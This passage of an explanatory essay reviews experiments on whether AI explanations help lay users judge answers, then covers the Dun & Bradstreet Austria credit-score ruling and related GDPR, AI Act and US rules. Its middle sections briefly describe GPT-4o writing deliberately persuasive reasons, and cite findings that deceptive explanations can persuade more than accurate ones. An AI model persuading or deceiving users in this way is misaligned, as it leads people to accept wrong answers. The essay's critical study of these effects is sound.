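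Even these two results are uncertain. In a simpler calculation in the same paper, the first difference is 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0, and the interval for the second also includes zero. Treating every judgement as independent gives a rough estimate of the missing comparison from the table. By this estimate, traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points, plus or minus 13, and changed acceptance of wrong ones by zero, plus or minus 14. There is some evidence that a trace helps people recognise a right answer, but it is unclear whether it also leads them to accept more wrong ones.

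### Arguments for and against

A chatbot could reasonably include arguments against its answer, since readers given only a justification have nothing to weigh it against. Researchers have made a related proposal, called evaluative AI, in which a system sets out the evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one.

Listing reasons why an answer might be wrong may make people more cautious without helping them find errors, because a model can write such reasons for any answer, right or wrong. In one problem from the study, DeepSeek R1 solved an integral correctly, and another model then argued that the solution might be wrong by listing mistakes people could make with such an integral, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or getting a sign wrong. The solution contained none of these mistakes, but only a reader who could do the calculation would know that.

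Caution helped more in this experiment than it usually would, because the AI was wrong half the time. If the AI had been right on 90% of the problems and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, the group with traces would have judged 72% of the answers correctly and the group with arguments for and against 66%. Someone who accepted every answer would have judged 90% correctly. However, people might accept answers from a more accurate model more readily.

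Palod and colleagues also asked participants before each problem whether they could solve it. The problems people said they couldn't solve come closest to a lay user's situation. On these, people who saw a justification were right 51% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 57% for those who saw arguments for and against and 59% for those who saw traces. On problems whose answer people said they knew immediately, those who saw only the AI's answer were right 80% of the time, compared with 62% of those who saw arguments for and against. Some people may have abandoned correct answers because of the objections. These subgroups are small, so the figures are only suggestive.

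### Helpful-looking reasons

After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the justifications, 72% of the arguments for and against, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the traces. The justifications were rated highest, but they came from a different model that had seen only the problem and the finished answer, so they couldn't have described how DeepSeek R1 solved it.

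When people rated a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgements were correct. So a trace that seemed muddled was a fairly good warning that the answer was wrong. A polished justification removes this warning, because a model can write one as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one.

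This may be why people with traces did as well as people with arguments for and against, despite finding the traces less helpful. A summary might also leave out some of the warning signs, which would be a reason to let users open the full trace. The difference between the trace and summary groups is too small to confirm that summaries have this flaw.

### Used cars and persuasive reasons

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found that written reasons helped slightly with an everyday task. Their 240 participants in Germany and Austria had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but were not dealers or appraisers. They judged whether the cars in 16 advertisements, which included photographs and technical details, were reasonably priced or overpriced. Three automotive experts had set the correct answers. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1 gave advice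 on every car, and its advice was correct for 75% of them.

Half of the participants saw reasons for the advice. In a separate split, half saw the model's assessments of the price based on the photographs alone and on the technical details alone, in addition to its overall assessment.

| What people saw | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
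| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with a reason | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with reasons | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

Reasons raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% (odds ratio 1.16, 95% interval 1.00 to 1.33), or the share of correct decisions by roughly three percentage points. The result was barely significant in the one-sided test that Mishra and colleagues had planned in advance. People followed correct advice more often when it came with reasons, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice. If the model had been right half the time and people had responded in the same way, the gain would have been about one percentage point.

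All four groups also scored below the 75% they would have achieved by following all of the AI's advice. Participants overrode correct advice more than twice as often as wrong advice, so the reasons helped mainly by discouraging them from overriding the AI.

The separate verdicts had a more worrying effect. People became more willing to follow the overall advice when the verdicts from the photographs and the technical details agreed, but their decisions did not change when the verdicts conflicted. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was not a sign of accuracy. This test is slightly unfair, because in ordinary life two separate assessments are often more reliable when they agree. But the same model judged both the photographs and the details, and a lay user has no way of knowing how independent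 its assessments are.

A model can also write deliberately persuasive reasons, as GPT-4o did in an experiment by Marusich and colleagues. Compared with predictions alone, only neutral reasons led people to follow the predictions significantly more often. Extremely persuasive reasons had a weaker effect, perhaps because participants found the exaggerated language unconvincing. These reasons also slowed people's decisions. In an exploratory analysis, reasons also led people to follow more wrong predictions.

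Ordinary explanations may therefore be more concerning than obvious attempts to persuade, since they give readers less reason to be suspicious. However, Marusich and colleagues tested only single messages that supported the model's actual prediction. They cite Danry and colleagues (2025), who found that deceptive explanations can be more persuasive than accurate ones.

### Reading the evidence

The traveller with the off-peak ticket would benefit more from a copy of the ticket conditions than from a better-worded reason. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) examined how people use such documents. They asked 208 people to assess a language model's verdicts on eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Each verdict came with a percentage showing how certain the model was and two documents that participants could open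 on the same page.

One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model classified this as false with 31% certainty. One of the documents explained that the claim was a misquotation, and that the original text said a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. A reader with no knowledge of engineering can see that this contradicts the claim.

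Participants chose between using the model's verdict and doing more research. A third saw a reason for the verdict, another third saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and the rest saw neither. Participants reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions and the explanations in 52%. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and three people never opened any.

| What people saw besides the documents | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
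|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty | 73% | 36% |
| Also a reason for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Also an explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |

The differences between the groups were not significant. All three groups used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, a much bigger gap than in the exam or used-car experiments. But the tasks differed, and people can choose to do more research without recognising that a verdict is wrong.

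Warren and colleagues conclude that having the documents allowed people to evaluate the model's verdicts successfully. This is likely, but the experiment can't establish it, because everyone had the documents. Their pilot study offers some informal support, since participants who were asked only to judge whether each claim was true often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit so that people would pay more attention to the AI. A reader with enough time could use the documents in place of both the AI's verdict and its explanation.

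Explanations reduced how much people read. Among participants without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that received one. The explanations quoted the documents directly, so readers could sometimes get what they needed from the quotation. This saves effort if the quotation is fair. Warren and colleagues warn that a selective quotation could be highly persuasive, and that people might not notice that it was selective if the documents were longer or more complex.

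The explanations of uncertainty were harder to use. For the windmill claim, one explanation was that the match between "expended to" in a document and "invested in building" in the claim made the model less certain that the claim was false. This may describe what influenced the model, but it's an odd reason to doubt the verdict. One participant found some of these explanations "very contradictory and confused".

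### What a source can't settle

Comparing a verdict with a document shows whether the model read the document correctly, but not whether the document is right. Warren and colleagues withheld the names of the sources so that participants' opinions of particular publishers wouldn't affect the results, and many participants complained. Some tried to guess a document's reliability from its style, and several gave it more credit if it contained statistics. A false document with plenty of numbers could mislead readers who do this. Someone with domain knowledge would be more likely to know which figures are plausible.

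Participants also relied on the model's certainty. They used 63% of its high-certainty verdicts and 47% of its low-certainty ones, although the researchers had made both kinds wrong equally often. As with the agreeing verdicts on used cars, this would be sensible if the more certain verdicts were right more often. To know whether they are, a lay user would need a record of how often the model has been right at each level of certainty.

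People are also less likely to open the evidence outside an experiment. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied answers to general-knowledge questions. According to Palod and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Warren and colleagues report that people relied less on wrong answers when those answers listed sources, although they clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. Kim and colleagues had checked that the sources contained correct, high-quality information, but chatbot users have no such guarantee because language models sometimes invent references.

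Sources may have helped even people who didn't open them, by making them think more carefully. But a list of links can also make an answer look well supported when nobody has checked it. Convenience, which also mattered in the maze experiments, probably explains part of the difference between these clicking rates and the behaviour of Warren and colleagues' participants, who already had the documents on the page. Fact-checking was also their assigned task, which may have contributed to the difference.

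Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves, as Mishra and colleagues also report. Contradictions are another useful clue because a reader can notice that two sentences conflict without knowing which is true. But a consistent explanation can still be wrong, and training a model to write more coherent reasons could remove this clue without making its answers more accurate.

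### New questions and new models

The stability assumption is hard even to define for a chatbot. A credit model receives the same kinds of input for every applicant, so a bank can compare new applicants with the people in the model's training data. A chatbot user might ask about a recipe, a rash and a rental contract. She can't see which of these the chatbot handles well, and its written reasons may sound equally competent for all three.

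A lay user can't be sure from her own experience whether to trust a chatbot's reasons. Lu and Yin found that people who get little feedback rely more on a model if it agrees with them where they feel sure of the answer. A keen cook can judge a chatbot's reasons about recipes, the subject where she needs its help least. If those reasons are good, she may go on to trust its reasons about contracts, which she can't judge.

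A user who asks a model for a more convincing reason could also get a different answer. Marusich and colleagues asked GPT-4o for predictions about the same 116 people three times, once each with a neutral, a persuasive and an extremely persuasive reason. For five people, the three predictions were not all the same, even though the facts were identical. Some of this may be random variation, and the researchers left such cases out of their experiment.

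The evidence behind an answer can also change. Warren and colleagues stored copies of their documents partly because website owners can edit or delete pages. If a chatbot provides only a link, the reader may find that the page no longer contains the passage the answer relied on.

Providers also replace the models themselves. An update can make an AI more accurate but leave its users with worse results, because the new version makes errors they haven't learned to expect. Bansal and colleagues showed this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), before chatbots became common.

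An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks a chatbot 50 questions about dates and 50 about converting units. The old model gets 30 of the dates and all of the conversions right, so it scores 80 out of 100. The user has learned to look up every date and accept every conversion, so she ends up with 100 correct answers. An update then raises the model's score to 95, with all 50 dates right but five conversions wrong. If she keeps her habits, she looks up the dates unnecessarily and accepts the five wrong conversions, so her own score falls from 100 to 95.

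Written reasons might help her notice the change if they made the new errors easier to see. The experiments described here can't test this, because they all used answers generated in advance. Newer models appeared before Marusich and colleagues had finished collecting data, so they gave those models the same instructions and compared the accuracy and wording of the output. They concluded that an experiment with the new explanations would probably give similar results. But that comparison applies to people using a model for the first time, not to people who have spent months learning the weaknesses of its predecessor.

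Bansal and colleagues proposed that developers penalise new errors when they retrain a model, so that an update doesn't break what users rely on. This is easier for a system with one task, because its developers can run the old and new versions on the same cases and count the differences. A chatbot's developers can do the same only for the questions they think to test.

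## The right to an explanation: the Austrian credit-score case

Someone whom a company has turned down needs that company's own reasons to challenge the refusal, whereas a chatbot user can ignore reasons she doesn't trust and look for a better source. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the person who was turned down a right to those reasons, and in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU decided what such an explanation has to achieve.

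### A phone contract for ten euros

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the judges call CK. Dun & Bradstreet, a company that rates people's credit, had run an automated check and found her creditworthiness insufficient. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic behind its rating. The company went to court, arguing that the parts of its method it had not disclosed were a trade secret.

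The company had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this didn't let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the company told her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, so CK sued again.

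The Vienna court that heard CK's second case noticed that the score the company had sent her showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her because of poor credit. Anyone can see the contradiction, but finding the reason for it requires access to the calculation.

The court appointed an expert, who listed what the company would have to disclose: the data it had used (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. A statistician could recalculate the score from this material, but CK would probably have needed the expert's help again to use it.

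### Why neither a formula nor a summary is enough

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Vienna court asked what "meaningful" requires, and the judges compared translations of the law. The Dutch version uses a word meaning "useful" and the Romanian version one meaning "relevant", while the English and German words can mean either easy to understand or of some value. The judges decided that these meanings complement each other.

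A company has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. Sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it.

An invented example shows why neither a bare formula nor a vague summary explains a rating. Suppose a rating is the average of three marks out of 100, and the operator requires 70. A customer gets 90 for her age, 80 for her sex and 10 for her address, so her rating is 60. It is true that her data were weighted equally, but so were the data of every customer the operator accepts. The formula, (age + sex + address) ÷ 3, doesn't help her without the marks, and a real formula would probably be much longer. If the company told her that her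 address had lowered her rating, and that a mark of 40 for it would have been enough, she would know what to dispute.

The judges suggested, but didn't require, an explanation very close to a counterfactual one. They said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

*Making Things Explainable vs Explaining* (Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani, 2021) describes a conflict between simplicity and completeness: a simple explanation leaves out information that some readers need, while a complete one buries it among details that most readers don't need. The paper proposes software that lets each reader explore the information and put together her own explanation. The ruling requires only an explanation that the person affected can follow. A statistician working on that person's behalf might still want the formula, even though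 the judges considered it insufficient for the person herself.

### Trade secrets

A company that considers part of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access when this would compromise a trade secret, and the judges held that the rule was incompatible with the GDPR.

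CK might therefore never see the formula, but a judge or an official could use it to check that the company's plain-language account is accurate. The knowledge assumption still applies to this check, but a judge or an official can appoint an expert.

### Contesting a decision and improving the next application

According to the Court of Justice of the EU, the main purpose of this right is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it. An explanation can serve this purpose even after the company replaces its model. If the company used the wrong address in March, that is still a reason to complain in September. But an applicant who wants to do better next time needs the model to stay the same, because such advice easily fails after an update, as in the case of the refused loan.

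The two purposes also call for different explanations. The customer in the invented example can't change her age, and few people would move house to get a cheap phone contract, so neither fact is useful as advice. But the company might have an old address for her, or she might object to being judged by where she lives. If a man with the same address and age would have passed, a lawyer would want to know that. A recourse method limited to changes the customer can make would leave this out, so a company that used one for all its explanations could hide the best grounds for contesting its decisions.

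### Reasons under American law and the AI Act

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons when they refuse credit. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It also lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

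Most readers could guess how some of the reasons on the regulation's sample form affected a decision. But the form also lists the number of recent inquiries on a credit report, which makes sense only to someone who knows that applying for credit can itself count against an applicant. American applicants therefore need some domain knowledge even to see which way a factor worked.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so the GDPR would apply instead to a fully automated refusal like CK's. Article 86 could matter more when a bank employee makes the final decision after seeing a score.

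| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | US Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Fully automated ones with serious effects | Ones based on high-risk AI, with serious effects | Refusals of credit, by a person or a program |
| What the person learns | How the company used her data to reach the result | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The principal reasons |
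| What she needs to know already | Enough about the subject to judge a reason | Enough about the subject to judge the main elements | Which way each factor counts, and whether it should |

All three rules concern decisions already made. None requires a lender to honour its explanation when the applicant reapplies, which Wachter and colleagues had proposed for counterfactuals.

The American rule is still in force. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, withdrew many guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons is in the regulation itself.

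The AI Act's timetable is less clear. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June. According to Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării*, rules for systems in high-risk areas such as education and employment now apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI built into products such as lifts apply from 2 August 2028. It is uncertain whether the delay covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter from the main requirements for high-risk systems, so an applicant can't count on it before December 2027.

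The GDPR may also change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that on 21 October 2026 the member states agreed their position on a separate set of amendments. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position. Until the Council and the Parliament agree on a text, people keep the right that CK relied on.

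### What the ruling has changed

Austria's data protection authority reacted within two weeks. In a letter to the trade association for financial service providers, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) warned that a general description of credit scoring would probably no longer be enough, that answers had to address the individual case, and that companies could face fines.

The privacy organisation noyb (2025) later published a decision in which the authority found that a credit agency had broken the GDPR by automatically calculating a consumer's rating and passing it on. The agency hadn't told the consumer that automated decision-making was involved. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* names the agency as KSV1870 and says that the consumer had been refused energy services. It also describes a case in which a court in Wiesbaden, Germany, ordered the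 credit agency SCHUFA to explain the factors behind one person's score of 85.96%.

Other rulings have limited who can use the right. In 2023 the EU's judges decided that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), applied this to the case of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019. A poor score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by instalments. A lower court held that this possibility entitled him to an explanation. The higher court overturned that judgment in June 2026 because nobody had established that the score had led to an actual decision that seriously affected him.

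This is a sensible reading of a right to have decisions explained, but it can make the right hard for a lay user to use. If a shop's website doesn't offer her payment by instalments, she may not know whether a program refused her or the shop never offers it. The German regional court LG Bayreuth eased part of this problem in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) by presuming that a company that pays for scores bases its decisions on them, unless somebody shows otherwise.

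On the same day in June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof also ruled that the general economic statistics behind a score are not personal data, so people can't demand them simply as part of their own file. PPC Land notes that the court left open whether an agency must disclose them when it explains an automated decision. *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) records a further request for the EU's court in Luxembourg to rule on automatic credit scoring.

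### Who can write an intelligible explanation

Courts can require an intelligible explanation, but someone at the company has to write it. In *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors*, Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025) tested whether more detailed rules help. Their 124 participants were taking a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning, and most had some work experience. Each spent about eight hours explaining an imaginary smartphone device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The device would rate a photograph of the eye from 0 (no disease) to 4 (severe), and nurses or volunteers would use it at mobile clinics and in patients' homes.

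The researchers gave each participant one of six policies to follow. Each short policy was a one-sentence request for plain and accessible explanations. The long ones added a list of requirements, including language that an eighth-grader (a pupil of about 13) could read. Each length came in three versions. One gave the purpose as protecting people's dignity, another gave it as helping people work with AI, and the third gave no purpose.

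The researchers judged only 2% of the results clear and accessible to end users, and the longer policy made no detectable difference. Nearly half of the participants had named patients as intended readers, and 81% had named medical professionals. Almost all highlighted parts of the eye photograph, often without explaining how to read the highlighting, and 79% reported a statistic called Cohen's kappa. One participant printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Another was sure the text was very plain because it explained the confusion matrix, a table developers use to count a model's errors.

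Abba Omar and colleagues had expected a good explanation to be much shorter. The patient would learn what the rating means, that it could be wrong, and how to decide what to do next.

The long policy got more participants to mention things such as the device's limitations and how to report harm, but it didn't make their writing any clearer. Participants were also poor judges of their own clarity. Thirty-one claimed to have evidence that their language was suitable, but the researchers agreed with only two of them.

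These results are probably worse than a careful company's would be. The participants had learned about technical explanation methods but had not been taught about the disease or how to talk to patients, and their grades depended on discussing the policy rather than complying with it. The researchers judged clarity themselves instead of asking patients, and they acknowledge that their knowledge of the field may have made them more critical. A company could hire a professional writer and test its letters on customers. But the long policy was more specific about language than the ruling in CK's case, so the ruling alone is unlikely to make companies write letters that customers understand.

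### Reading on someone's behalf

The best argument for the right is that people other than the recipient can read the explanation. CK's case involved a lawyer, a data protection authority and a court-appointed expert. Such readers could have used much of what the participants in the experiment wrote, since 68% of the participants explained individual results in a way that a machine learning expert could follow.

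An advocate who reads many explanations can also find patterns that no applicant could see in her own letter. If 40 out of 50 letters cited the address as the reason, and all 40 applicants lived in the same two postcodes, the advocate would have good reason to ask the company how it rates addresses. CK's persistence also helped people who never complained, because it led to the removal of the Austrian rule on trade secrets and prompted the authority's letter to a whole industry.

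But this kind of help is slow. The Luxembourg court ruled more than five years after the first decision in CK's favour, and it sent the case back to Vienna for a decision on what the company must tell her. Few people would pursue a case for that long over a €10 phone contract. Experts can also miss what an explanation shows them, as clinicians did with the biased pneumonia model, although a regulator has more time than a doctor and can compare many cases.

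Some critics would rather rely on testing and oversight. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that people with a grievance mostly want something done about it, and that an explanation may not achieve this. Auditors could examine a system's inputs and outputs without knowing how it works internally. In CK's case, a regulator could have asked the company for the scores it had reported to 1,000 people and the scores it had sent its clients for the same people, then counted how many didn't match. CK discovered her mismatch only by fighting for an explanation, but a test like this would also protect people who never ask for one.

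Abba Omar and colleagues report that end users tend not to want detailed technical explanations because they don't expect to understand them. They care more about whether a company is using a model, what data it uses, and what outside auditors have found.

Testing is a weaker protection against mistakes about one person. An audit might find that a system is right 99% of the time, but that doesn't help someone whose file contains a stranger's debts. To discover the error, she needs a copy of her data and a plain statement of what counted against her. A right to an explanation is most useful to a lay user here, because she can recognise a debt that isn't hers without knowing anything about lending. Testing is better suited to checking whether the system treats people like her fairly, which a letter about her own case can hardly show.

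The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems include testing and human oversight, but the EU has postponed these and other rules to December 2027. Until then, much of the checking will depend on people who complain, as CK did.
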